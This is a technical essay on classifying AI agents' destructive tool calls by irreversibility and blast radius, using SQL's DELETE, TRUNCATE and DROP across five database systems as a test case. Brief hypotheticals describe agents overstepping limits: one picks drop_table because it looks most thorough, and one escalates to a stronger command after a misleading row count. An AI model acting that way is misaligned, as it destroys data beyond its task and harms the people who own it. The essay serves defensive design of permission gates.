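# Classifying AI agent actions by irreversibility and blast radius, with SQL's DROP, TRUNCATE and DELETE as the model

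## AI agents, tool calls and the comparison with SQL

An AI agent is software in which a language model acts on other systems as well as writing text. Agents edit files, query databases, send email and rent servers. Some of these actions permanently destroy things, so whoever runs an agent has to decide what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what to forbid. A common approach is to grade each action by its irreversibility (roughly, how hard it is to undo) and its blast radius (how much it could affect). SQL, the standard language for working with databases, has three commands for removing data: DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP. They seem to increase in severity in that order, which suggests using them as a model for grading an agent's other destructive actions.

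### One tool call from start to finish

A language model on its own produces only text. In August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts, the US standards agency NIST published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which describes the leading design for agents. In this design, developers place a general-purpose model inside a layer of ordinary software that lets it operate tools. A tool is a function the software can run, such as a web search or a file deletion. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named function with given arguments. NIST separates tools that can only read from tools that can also write, and an agent needs a tool that can write before it can destroy anything.

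Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, its clients and one or more servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, and the MCP overview gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an example. The server is the program that supplies the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server to carry messages between them.

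Suppose a user of such an application types "remove the test accounts". The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` message and received the name, description and expected arguments of every tool. The host passes these to the model along with the user's sentence. The model outputs a request to use a tool called `execute_sql`, with a line of SQL as the argument. The host can then apply its rules and let the call through, show it to the user or stop it. If the host allows the call, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the SQL, which changes the database. The server returns a result, such as the number of rows deleted, and the client passes it to the model so the work can continue. The accounts stay intact if the call is stopped before the server runs it, but after that the user depends on whatever means of recovery exist.

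The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes an `execute_sql` tool among its examples. The tool takes a region and a query, and the query can be any string, so the tool's name does not show whether a call will read one row or drop a table. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small language models, assigns the risk rating to the call, meaning the tool together with its arguments. A bulk delete with a filter can rate lower than the same delete without one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a coarser system, in which a proxy intercepts messages to the server and labels each tool once from its name, description and argument format. The proxy never inspects the arguments of a particular call, so `execute_sql` carries the same labels whether the query reads a row or drops a table.

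### Permission tiers and confirmation gates

A confirmation gate holds a tool call until a person approves or refuses it. The Model Context Protocol recommends a gate but does not require one. Under its recommendations, a person should always be able to deny a call, and the application should show the user the arguments before sending them. Whoever builds the host decides what form the prompt takes. The release announcement for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes a way for a tool to pause partway through a call and ask the user for confirmation.

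Requiring human approval for every tool call does not work well. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for running personal agents, notes that an agent needing approval for everything would be unusable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds the problem of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts start to click approve by reflex and the approval step no longer protects anything.

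A permission tier is a class of tool calls that share one rule. *SemaClaw* has two tiers. Tools that act only within the agent's own workspace run without asking, and anything that reaches files, outside services or user-installed servers needs consent each time. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three: "autonomous" for low-risk, reversible actions, "notify" for medium-risk actions that proceed while an operator is aware of them, and "approve" for high-risk or irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* also has rules that block an action unconditionally, and these take priority over everything else. Together, these schemes use four rules: run freely, run and notify, ask first, and refuse.

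An automatic classifier, rather than a person, can decide whether a tool call runs. Claude Code has screened calls this way by default on several plans since August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes manual approval as the fallback after repeated blocks.

### Two ways for a deletion to be bad

Sorting tool calls into tiers requires some measure of how bad a mistake would be. Irreversibility is the degree to which the available people and tools cannot restore the state that existed before the call. Blast radius is the most that one call could change, given its arguments, its credentials and whatever depends on its target.

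Irreversibility and blast radius can vary independently. Vanlightly's *Remediation* mentions a file permanently deleted from a local disk with no backup. The deletion can't be undone, but its blast radius may be a single file. Now suppose an agent moves a shared folder of forty thousand files into a trash area that keeps its contents for thirty days. That call affects far more files, but anyone with access to the trash can reverse it within the thirty days. A rule that only counted files would block the folder move and allow the permanent deletion. A rule that considered only reversibility would do the opposite, even though the missing folder could halt an office's work until somebody found it.

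Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, similarly separate permission from reversibility. An agent may have every permission it needs to call a tool even if nobody could undo a mistake made with it. The paper also distinguishes reversibility from severity, because a reversible action may still cause serious harm before someone undoes it.

A single scale that combines reversibility and consequence can obscure how easily an action can be undone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action this way, from reading data to creating further agents. Through much of the list, actions become harder to undo: a draft is rated fully reversible, an internal case note reversible, a code merge semi-reversible, and a message to a customer hard to reverse. But the next class up, which includes blocking a card or making a trade within its cancellation window,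 is rated "partially reversible", so it seems easier to undo than the class below it. It presumably ranks higher because of what it can do to a customer's money.

### Tables, transactions and logs

A few database terms are needed before the comparison can be stated properly. A table holds records of one kind, and each row is one record. A table named `customers` might have three rows:

| id | name | city |
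|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lisbon |
| 2 | Ben | Leeds |
| 3 | Chloe | Lyon |

A transaction is a group of changes that the database treats as a single all-or-nothing step. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice's bank account to Bob's, where the debit and the credit must both happen or both fail. According to MySQL's *autocommit, Commit, and Rollback*, committing a transaction makes its changes permanent and visible to other users, and rolling it back cancels them all.

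An agent could open a transaction on the table above and delete Ben's row. A query inside the transaction would then return two customers. Rolling back would restore the row, and the query would return three again, but if the agent committed the deletion first, a rollback could no longer undo it. Microsoft's *TRUNCATE TABLE (Transact-SQL)* gives a similar example for TRUNCATE in the company's SQL Server database system. It empties a three-row table inside a transaction, then rolls back, and all three rows return.

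This protection lasts only while a transaction is open, and often each transaction covers only a single command. MySQL starts each connection in autocommit mode, in which every statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. PostgreSQL has the same default, according to its *BEGIN* documentation. So if an agent sends a DELETE on its own through `execute_sql`, and the server does not wrap it in a transaction, the deletion is committed before the model receives the result.

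All of this depends on the transaction log, the file in which a database records its transactions and the changes each one made. According to Microsoft's *The transaction log*, SQL Server reads the log to roll back transactions and to return to a consistent state after a crash. An administrator can also restore an old backup and replay the logged changes, which with full logging allows recovery to a chosen point in time. Data can therefore survive a committed deletion, but recovering it requires a backup, an intact series of logs and a person with access to both, and the agent that ran the DELETE may have none of these.

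### The proposal

DELETE removes the rows that match its WHERE condition, or every row if there is no condition. TRUNCATE removes every row but keeps the table, with its columns, constraints and indexes. DROP TABLE removes the table itself and, in PostgreSQL, its indexes, rules, triggers and constraints. SQL Server logs each row that DELETE removes, but for TRUNCATE it logs only the release of the storage pages that held the rows.

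The proposal under test would rank an agent's tools as these commands seem to rank, with stricter controls at each level. For a mailbox, deleting chosen messages would correspond to DELETE, emptying the mailbox to TRUNCATE, and closing the account that contains it to DROP. An agent might delete chosen messages and notify the owner, wait for approval before emptying the mailbox, and have no permission to close the account. The same three levels would apply to files in a folder or machines in a cloud project.

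Using SQL's deletion commands to classify agent actions is an idea to examine, not an established standard. *Agent Tool Permission Control* comes close to it with a hypothetical agent that has to clean up some data and can use `delete_records`, `truncate_db` or `drop_table`. The agent picks `drop_table` because it looks the most thorough, and according to the article, the missing step is a check of the blast radius. The article does not rank the three tools. Graded lists of agent actions already exist that don't draw on SQL, so the comparison has to offer more than general advice to be careful with deletion. It is attractive because many engineers already know the commands and each has a definite effect: DELETE removes some of a table's rows, TRUNCATE removes all of them, and DROP removes the table itself.

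The word "seem" matters in the proposal because the definitions of DROP, TRUNCATE and DELETE rank the commands by what they remove, not by how hard the loss is to undo. People get the second ranking wrong. For example, the rule file of *guardrail 0.1.0*, a package that screens commands, blocks TRUNCATE on the grounds that it deletes all rows without logging and cannot be rolled back. Microsoft's three-row example contradicts this for SQL Server.

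Practitioners' rules mostly do not rank the three commands. Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026) advises that a database account for AI-assisted analysis needs permission to read, but not to use DROP, DELETE or TRUNCATE. This seems reasonable for an agent that has no reason to change anything. Bytebase, a vendor of database tools, recommends in *How to prevent AI agent from dropping your production database* one rule for live databases that rejects DROP, TRUNCATE and any DELETE without a WHERE. A script on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish tutorials, puts the same three on one list of patterns that should never run without human approval, along with `rm -rf`, the shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

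A single list is simple to write and check, but it ignores the difference between emptying a table and removing it. An agent with a legitimate need to clear a scratch table gets the same answer as one about to drop the customer records. The Bytebase and DEV Community rules do keep one cruder distinction, between a DELETE with a condition and a DELETE without one. As stated, that distinction depends on the wording of the command, so `DELETE FROM customers WHERE true` counts as having a condition even though it removes every customer.

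At least one product treats the commands differently, but not in the order the proposal would predict. Coutermarsh's *Introducing the PlanetScale MCP server* describes a server from the database company PlanetScale that blocks any DELETE without a WHERE and disallows TRUNCATE altogether. DROP removes the most of the three, but it counts as a change to the database's structure, and for such changes the server prompts the model to ask a person for confirmation before proceeding. This safeguard works only if the model does ask.

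PlanetScale may have good reasons for this order, and a ranking by severity may not suit its purposes. Whether such a ranking is suitable in general depends on how the destructive things agents do resemble destructive SQL commands and how they differ.

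## What DROP, TRUNCATE and DELETE do in five database systems

The same DELETE, TRUNCATE or DROP command can be easy to undo in one database system and close to final in another, because systems carry out the removal differently. The five compared here are PostgreSQL and MySQL, which are open source; SQL Server and Oracle Database, which are commercial; and Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data.

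### How each command removes data

In PostgreSQL, DELETE marks rows as deleted but leaves them on disk until a clean-up process called vacuuming physically removes them later. Each row stores the numeric identifiers of the earliest and latest transactions that can read it. *PostgreSQL Internals* (2019) explains that DELETE scans the table and writes the current transaction's identifier into the second of these fields in each row it deletes. Later transactions then can't read the row.

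PostgreSQL keeps a table's rows in a file and records the file's number in its list of tables. TRUNCATE creates a new, empty file, changes the number in the list, and schedules the old file for deletion when the transaction commits. In the example in *PostgreSQL Internals*, a table's file number changes from 16384 to 16387. If the user rolls back instead, PostgreSQL restores the old number and deletes the new file. TRUNCATE doesn't go through the rows, so the work hardly depends on how many there are. On a table of a million rows, it took about 10 milliseconds, while DELETE took about 2.3 seconds.

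Oracle's *TRUNCATE TABLE* recommends TRUNCATE over dropping and recreating a table, because TRUNCATE keeps the table. After a DROP, somebody has to grant the permissions again, rebuild the indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches), constraints and triggers, and set the storage options. TRUNCATE empties the indexes along with the table. In SQL Server and MySQL, it also restarts the counter that automatically numbers new rows, while PostgreSQL continues from the old value unless the command includes `RESTART IDENTITY`.

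MySQL's *TRUNCATE TABLE Statement* describes truncation as dropping the table and creating it again. The user ends up with an empty table with the same definition, but the server treats the command as a change to the database's structure, which affects rollback and permissions.

### What "without logging each row" means

The rule in *guardrail* that blocks TRUNCATE as unlogged and impossible to roll back repeats an old belief about SQL Server. SQLskills, a database training company, tests the logging claim in *A SQL Server DBA myth a day*. Its script fills a table with 1,280 rows, each filling a whole storage page, and waits until the log holds only two records. After the script runs TRUNCATE, the log holds 541 records. TRUNCATE is therefore logged, but with fewer than one record per row.

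Most of those records describe the release of storage. SQL Server released the first eight pages one at a time and the rest in blocks of eight. If each page had held a hundred smaller rows, the same 1,280 pages would have held 128,000 rows. TRUNCATE would still have written roughly 541 records, while DELETE would have written at least 128,000.

These records lack the contents of the rows. A rollback can still work because the pages hold the data until SQL Server releases them in a background task after the commit. After that, the log alone cannot rebuild the rows, and recovery needs a backup that contains them. One reader of the SQLskills article reports recovering every row this way with full logging switched on, by backing up the log after a TRUNCATE and restoring the database to a moment before the command.

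The myth may have started with Microsoft. Another reader quotes the words "Because TRUNCATE TABLE is not logged" from the SQL Server 2000 manual. That reader had also heard that nobody could roll back a TRUNCATE, and had spent years writing complicated DELETE scripts instead.

MySQL keeps a binary log, which other servers can replay to maintain copies of the database. MySQL always records a TRUNCATE in this log as a single statement. A server that replays the statement empties its own copy of the table, so a live copy of the database does not protect against a mistaken TRUNCATE.

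### Locks and other users

A lock stops other users from doing conflicting work on the same data. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* documentation, DELETE takes a lock that lets others keep reading the table and changing other rows. TRUNCATE and DROP take the strongest lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which blocks even plain reads. PostgreSQL normally holds it until the transaction ends. In SQL Server, TRUNCATE also locks the whole table, whereas DELETE may lock only individual rows.

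A developer might build a confirmation gate by having the agent run its command inside an open transaction, show a person the result and commit only after approval. With a DELETE, other users can keep reading the table while the person decides, but a TRUNCATE in PostgreSQL blocks all other queries on the table until the person answers.

In PostgreSQL, TRUNCATE can also cause transactions that are already running to read wrong data. A transaction can work from a snapshot, a fixed view of the data at one moment. After a DELETE, a transaction with an older snapshot still sees the deleted rows. After a TRUNCATE, it sees an empty table, according to PostgreSQL's *Caveats*. This doesn't happen if the transaction had already used the table, because its lock makes the TRUNCATE wait. For example, if the orders table is truncated after a monthly report has read the customers table but before it reads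 the orders, the report could show every customer as having no orders.

### Triggers and the missing audit trail

A trigger is a procedure that the database runs automatically when something happens to a table. A row-level delete trigger runs once for each deleted row and receives that row's contents. Companies often use one to fill an audit table that records what each account deleted and when.

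TRUNCATE skips the delete triggers that copy deleted rows to an audit table, because it doesn't process rows individually. Microsoft explains that TRUNCATE can't activate a trigger because it doesn't log individual row deletions. TRUNCATE also bypasses delete triggers in MySQL. If an agent empties a table this way, the audit table stays unchanged. The company then has no copies from the trigger, and an alarm that watches the audit table for large deletions doesn't go off, even though every row was deleted.

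PostgreSQL offers a partial remedy, a separate type of trigger that fires once per TRUNCATE command and receives no rows (PostgreSQL, *TRUNCATE*). Riggs's *Truncate Triggers*, the proposal for this feature, mentions a workaround for people who want the row-level calls. The new trigger can run an ordinary DELETE before the truncation starts, and the DELETE fires the row triggers. This restores the audit trail but gives up the speed that was the reason to use TRUNCATE.

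In MySQL, TRUNCATE usually returns "0 rows affected", which, according to the manual, should be read as "no information". An agent that checks its work by the row count could conclude that it had removed nothing, and might then try a stronger command.

### Why PostgreSQL has a separate TRUNCATE privilege

In PostgreSQL, TRUNCATE requires its own privilege (a permission that an account holds on a table), even though an account with the DELETE privilege can already remove every row. In *Why does TRUNCATE require a special privilege?*, Fernandes (2026) asked the PostgreSQL mailing list why.

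PostgreSQL's developers had argued for years about who should be allowed to truncate a table. At first only the table's owner could. Stephen Frost suggested that the DELETE privilege should be enough, but Tom Lane disagreed because TRUNCATE takes a much stronger lock and breaks the snapshots of other transactions. Lane (2006), in *Re: TRUNCATE, VACUUM, ANALYZE privileges*, added that TRUNCATE effectively performs "an implicit disable-triggers operation". Any account with the DELETE privilege could therefore have used it to avoid the audit trail.

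Restricting TRUNCATE to owners also had a drawback. In the thread that began with Frost's *TRUNCATE, VACUUM, ANALYZE privileges*, David Gould complained that jobs that regularly emptied tables had to run with more permissions than they should have, because nobody could grant TRUNCATE by itself. An agent that needs to clear a scratch table has the same problem. If only owners can truncate, the agent has to become an owner, which also lets it drop the table.

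The developers eventually added a separate TRUNCATE privilege. In his 2026 reply to Fernandes, Lane explained that this let owners grant TRUNCATE without changing what existing DELETE grants allowed. Otherwise, every account that already held DELETE would have gained TRUNCATE when its database was upgraded.

Adrian Klaver gave another reason in the same thread, based on foreign keys. A foreign key requires a value in one table to match a row in another, so that, for example, every order line belongs to an existing order. An administrator can set it to block the deletion of any order that still has lines, which also stops a DELETE with no WHERE. `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` ignores that setting and empties the table of order lines too, so Klaver concluded that TRUNCATE has greater potential for harm.

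The other systems split these permissions differently:

- In Snowflake, TRUNCATE has its own privilege and DROP requires ownership.
- In SQL Server, truncating requires ALTER, which also lets an account change the table's structure.
- In MySQL it requires DROP, so an account that can truncate a table can also remove it.
- In Oracle, an account that wants to truncate a table in someone else's schema (a named group of tables) needs `DROP ANY TABLE`, a privilege that reaches far beyond the one table.

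In PostgreSQL and Snowflake, an administrator can directly grant an agent permission to truncate tables but not drop them. In MySQL and Oracle, the administrator would have to wrap the TRUNCATE in a stored procedure, a small program inside the database that runs with its author's permissions, and let the agent call only that procedure. Microsoft suggests the same approach for SQL Server.

### Rollback and recovery compared

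The table shows what each system allows under ordinary settings. "Backup and log" means restoring an earlier backup and replaying the log to just before the mistake.

| System | Command | Rollback before commit | What restores the data after commit | For how long | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | DELETE | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | DELETE |
| PostgreSQL | TRUNCATE | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | TRUNCATE |
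| PostgreSQL | DROP | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | Owner of table or schema, or superuser |
| SQL Server | DELETE | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | DELETE |
| SQL Server | TRUNCATE | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | ALTER on the table |
| SQL Server | DROP | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | ALTER on the schema, or CONTROL on the table |
| MySQL | DELETE | Yes | Backup and log | While both exist | DELETE |
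| MySQL | TRUNCATE | No | Backup and log | While both exist | DROP |
| MySQL | DROP | No | Backup and log | While both exist | DROP |
| Oracle | DELETE | Yes | FLASHBACK TABLE | While the undo data lasts | DELETE |
| Oracle | TRUNCATE | No | Reverting the whole database, or backup and log | Depends on the settings | Own schema, or DROP ANY TABLE |
| Oracle | DROP | No | FLASHBACK TABLE, from the recycle bin | Until a purge | Own schema, or DROP ANY TABLE |
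| Snowflake | DELETE | Yes | A copy of the table from before the command | 24 hours by default | DELETE |
| Snowflake | TRUNCATE | Yes | A copy of the table from before the command | 24 hours by default | TRUNCATE |
| Snowflake | DROP | No | UNDROP TABLE | 24 hours by default | OWNERSHIP |

Before a transaction commits, PostgreSQL and SQL Server can roll back DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP. Snowflake can roll back DELETE and TRUNCATE, and MySQL and Oracle can roll back only DELETE. No system can roll back DROP but not TRUNCATE, or TRUNCATE but not DELETE. Gigoyan (2022) demonstrates rollback in SQL Server by creating a table inside a transaction and then rolling back, which removes the table.

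The difference comes from how each system classifies TRUNCATE. Database manuals separate commands that change data from commands that change structure, and in MySQL, Oracle and Snowflake a structural command commits immediately. DROP is structural in every system. MySQL also classifies TRUNCATE as structural, while Snowflake's *Transactions* lists it with DELETE among the commands that change data. Treatment of TRUNCATE can differ even between one company's products. Microsoft's SQL Server can roll it back, but Azure Synapse Analytics, a Microsoft data warehouse with nearly the same command language, does not allow it inside a transaction.

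A structural command can also make earlier changes permanent. MySQL commits any open transaction before it runs a DROP or a TRUNCATE. Suppose an agent opens a transaction and deletes three customers. While waiting for somebody to check the result, it truncates a scratch table, which its rules allow. The truncation may be harmless, but it also commits the customer deletions, so a rollback can no longer undo them.

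Contrary to expectation, a committed DROP in Oracle is usually easier to undo than a committed TRUNCATE. A dropped table normally goes to a recycle bin, and `FLASHBACK TABLE ... TO BEFORE DROP` restores it (Oracle, *FLASHBACK TABLE*). The command requires only the privileges needed to drop the table, so the account that dropped it by mistake can usually restore it. A truncated table does not go to the bin, and neither a rollback nor `FLASHBACK TABLE` can recover its rows.

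An Oracle TRUNCATE also prevents FLASHBACK TABLE from returning the table to any time before the truncation. FLASHBACK TABLE restores deleted rows from undo data, the old versions of rows that Oracle keeps for a while. If an agent deletes some rows at 10:00 and truncates the table at 10:05, the command can no longer return the table to 9:59. An administrator may still be able to revert the whole database or restore a backup, but reverting the database also removes everything that other people have done since.

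Oracle empties the recycle bin when it needs the space, starting with indexes, so a dropped table has no guaranteed number of days there. A user can also purge the bin, and a `DROP` with `PURGE` skips it. A restored table lacks its foreign keys to other tables, and its indexes and triggers come back with system-generated names.

In Snowflake, all three commands can be undone for a limited time. `UNDROP TABLE` restores a dropped table, and Snowflake's *UNDROP TABLE* gives a default period of 24 hours. The command fails if somebody has since created a table with the same name, but renaming the new table solves this. To recover deleted or truncated rows, a user copies the table as it stood just before the statement ran. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* explains that customers on the more expensive editions can extend the period to 90 days and that setting it to zero disables this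 recovery. When the period ends, permanent tables spend seven more days in a store called Fail-safe, from which only Snowflake can recover them.

Here too, DROP is slightly easier to undo than TRUNCATE. According to Snowflake's *TRUNCATE TABLE*, a dropped table keeps its load history, the record of which files have already been loaded into it, while TRUNCATE permanently deletes that record. Even if someone recovers all the rows after a truncation, an automatic job may load the same files again and create duplicates.

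### An orders table under four commands

In this example, a shop's `orders` table has 1,000,000 rows. A row-level delete trigger copies each deleted order into an `orders_audit` table, and a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) named `open_orders` lists unfinished orders. An agent is supposed to remove three test orders. It sends one command, which the server commits immediately, so none of the five systems can roll it back.

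The agent sends `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id IN (17, 18, 19)`, and the three rows turn out to be real orders. If a trigger saved the deleted rows to `orders_audit`, somebody can copy them back in a few minutes. Without an audit table, an administrator of PostgreSQL, SQL Server or MySQL would restore a backup on a separate machine, replay the log to just before the deletion and copy the three rows across. In Oracle and Snowflake, somebody can query the table as it was a few minutes earlier and reinsert the missing rows.

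**DELETE without WHERE.** The agent leaves out the condition and deletes all 1,000,000 orders. The table, its indexes and its view remain. The trigger runs for each row, so `orders_audit` holds every order and the shop can rebuild the table from it. The other ways to recover the data are the same as for three rows. In Oracle, FLASHBACK TABLE can also return the entire table to an earlier time if the undo data reaches back far enough and an administrator had already allowed Oracle to move the table's rows.

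The agent sends `TRUNCATE TABLE orders`. The shop loses the same million rows, but this time none are written to `orders_audit`, which would have been the easiest place to restore them from. In PostgreSQL, SQL Server and MySQL, recovering the rows now requires a backup. Oracle also requires one, unless the administrator is willing to revert the whole database. In Snowflake, the administrator can still recover the rows by copying the table as it was before the command.

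In SQL Server and MySQL, TRUNCATE also restarts the numbering. If the shop keeps trading while the administrator works, a new customer receives order number 1, which is already on another customer's invoice. Whoever merges the restored orders with the new ones must then decide which order keeps the number.

Suppose an `order_items` table has 3,000,000 rows, each tied to an order by a foreign key. In PostgreSQL, a plain DROP would fail because other objects depend on `orders`, so the agent sends `DROP TABLE orders CASCADE`. This removes the table with its million rows, its indexes and its trigger, and also the view `open_orders`. PostgreSQL removes only the foreign key constraint from `order_items` and leaves all its rows in place.

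`TRUNCATE orders CASCADE`, supposedly the milder of the two commands, would also have emptied `order_items`, destroying 4,000,000 rows rather than 1,000,000. Ranking the commands by scope therefore requires knowing their options and which other tables refer to the target.

SQL Server has no CASCADE option for dropping a table and rejects the drop while a foreign key references the table. MySQL accepts the keyword but ignores it, so it also rejects the drop. Oracle's `DROP TABLE ... CASCADE CONSTRAINTS` removes the foreign key and moves the table to the recycle bin. Snowflake's *DROP TABLE* lists CASCADE as the default for ordinary tables, so a plain DROP succeeds without a warning, and later queries on `open_orders` return an error.

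Recovering from a completed DROP requires a backup in PostgreSQL, but only a single command in Oracle or Snowflake. A permission rule that blocked DROP but allowed TRUNCATE would protect a company using Oracle from a mistake it could probably reverse in a minute, but not from one that might require restoring a backup and losing a day's trade.

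## Irreversibility: what can be restored, by whom and for how long

In the orders example, an administrator with a suitable backup could recover the rows after any of the four commands, but the agent that sent the command often could not. A call's irreversibility depends on who is trying to undo it, what they have saved and how much time has passed. Automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, has an exact definition of a reversible action that includes none of these factors. The definition is a useful starting point because its gaps are easy to see.

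### The definition from automated planning

In automated planning, a state is a set of facts. An action can run only when certain facts hold (its preconditions), and it then adds some facts and deletes others. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action reversible if other actions can return the system to its original state. Let a[s] be the state after action a runs in state s. The action is reversible over a set of states S if, for every s in S where it can run, some sequence of actions π gives π[a[s]] = s.

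The sequence π may differ from one starting state to another. Morak and colleagues also define a stricter property, uniform reversibility, in which one fixed sequence works for every starting state. An agent's host could then store one undo sequence for each action and run it without inspecting the data.

Undoing an UPDATE requires knowing the value it overwrote. Suppose Ana, customer number 1, lives in Lisbon, and an agent sends `UPDATE customers SET city = 'Leeds' WHERE id = 1`. A second UPDATE can reverse this by setting her city back to Lisbon. But if Ana had lived in Porto, the table would look the same after the agent's command, and an undo written in advance to restore Lisbon would be wrong. Adding `AND city = 'Lisbon'` to the agent's command solves the problem. The command then changes the row only if the old city was Lisbon, so that undo is correct whenever the command has changed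 something.

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same undo works in every state only if the action's preconditions already determine every fact that the action or its undo touches. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 1` fails this test because it identifies a row without stating what the row contains, so the row can be restored only if someone saved its contents first.

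The 2026 paper also proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a general action, such as "load any package onto any truck", is reversible from all the states that fit a given description. The proof concerns descriptions of unlimited complexity, so the question may still be answerable for a particular system. In *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (2013), Weber, Wada and colleagues built an undo tool for Amazon's cloud service. It records the state of a customer's machines and disks at a checkpoint, and a planning program later searches for a sequence of operations that restores that state. Checking a model of 35 operations for reversibility meant solving 1,330 small planning problems, which took 11 seconds.

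To get this result, the researchers had to relax the definition. Starting a virtual machine does not exactly reverse stopping it, because some properties, such as a temporary network address, may not come back. The tool therefore has the user list the properties that matter and ignores the rest, so whether stopping a machine counts as reversible depends on whether anyone needs the old address. Deleting a disk had no reverse, so the tool substitutes a "pseudo-delete" and carries out the real deletion only when the user commits.

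### What the definition leaves out

An action can be reversible under the planning definition even if the agent has no access to the means of undoing it. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* notes that cloud customers have limited visibility of the systems they rent and only indirect control over them. When only the provider can restore a disk, the customer has to ask and may have to wait. The customer's agent can do even less if it has permission to delete disks but not to open support requests.

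Cost is also missing. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget k if undoing it costs no more than k. Its example is an online shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. Undoing "place order" costs 3, because the agent has to cancel the order, find the item again and add it again to get back to a full cart. If the item has already shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling the order, and the total rises to 12.

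Those totals assume that nothing goes wrong. In the model, adding an item can fail because it has sold out, and the agent then has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost of undoing an order has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent get human approval for an action whose worst case has no acceptable limit. Applied literally, this rule is very cautious because the model contains no probabilities. A step that fails once in a million attempts produces the same unlimited worst case as one that fails half the time.

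The shopping example has a deadline as well, since the agent can cancel only until the item ships. The model treats "shipped" and "not shipped" as two states and does not include how long an order stays unshipped. That length matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. A thirty-day trash folder gives the owner time to notice a mistake, but a shop that dispatches orders within ten minutes probably does not.

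Finally, the definition covers the state of the system but not what people have learned from it. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, met this problem when they built an undo tool for an email server. If an operator rewinds the server, repairs a faulty spam filter and brings the server back up to the present, messages that a user has already read may change or disappear. The server is in a better state than before, but it looks inconsistent to the user. This problem would not arise if nobody had seen the earlier state.

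### Five recovery classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn several of these omissions into conditions. Exact restoration, in their scheme, has three requirements:

- Something must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The party that made the change must already be able to write the old state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

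Suppose an agent mistakenly changes a price in an online shop from €100 to €10. The agent can fully undo the change if the shop keeps a price history, the agent has permission to raise prices, and nobody has opened the page. If the agent is only allowed to lower prices, it needs a manager to restore the old one. If a customer has already ordered at €10, restoring the price does not cancel the order. An audit log could help recover the old price, but the agent would still need permission to restore it, and customers who saw the offer would still know about it.

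The scheme has five classes, R0 to R4. For each class, the last column of the table gives a tool with that label in the paper's registry, which lists 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Run freely | `git_diff_staged`, which shows pending changes to files |
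| R1, restorable | The call meets all three conditions | Run and notify | `git_commit`, which saves changes to a project's history |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask first, or use a budget approved in advance | `create_table` in SQLite |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call affects access, credentials, availability or physical things | Ask first, every time | `git_reset`, which withdraws changes from the next commit |
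| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never run without explicit authorisation | `write_query`, which changes data in SQLite |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a call the system does not recognise counts as R4. Whoever runs the agent can record a reason for giving a call a lower class, except when the call discloses information. Saving a copy before every call can also lower a call's class. An edit to a private file then becomes R1, but only if the system confirms the copy before the edit goes ahead.

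These criteria put similar database operations in different classes. A committed DELETE in PostgreSQL is R3 if only an administrator can reach the backup. In Oracle, a dropped table that comes back from the recycle bin without its foreign keys appears to be R2, while a TRUNCATE that only an administrator can reverse is R3, even though TRUNCATE removes less than DROP.

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later, but a notification sent as a side effect does not raise an action's class. If an agent edits a support ticket and the system emails the new text to the customer, the edit could count as restorable although the customer has a copy. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between deliberate messages and side effects needs clearer guidance.

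R3 has a different problem. It includes every change to access or availability, however easily the agent could reverse it. An agent that removes a colleague's access to a folder might be able to restore it a second later. There are good reasons to ask before such a call, but they concern the harm it could do in the meantime. That is a matter of severity, which the paper otherwise keeps separate from reversibility.

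*Revisable by Design (2026)* counts an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. An action that takes unlimited effort to recover from would be irreversible by this definition, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R3. Two systems that use the word "irreversible" can therefore apply different rules to the same action.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation makes up for an effect without erasing it. Compensation began in 1980s database research as a way to improve performance. A transaction that runs for hours can lock data that other people need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, which they called a saga. Each shorter transaction commits by itself and releases its locks.

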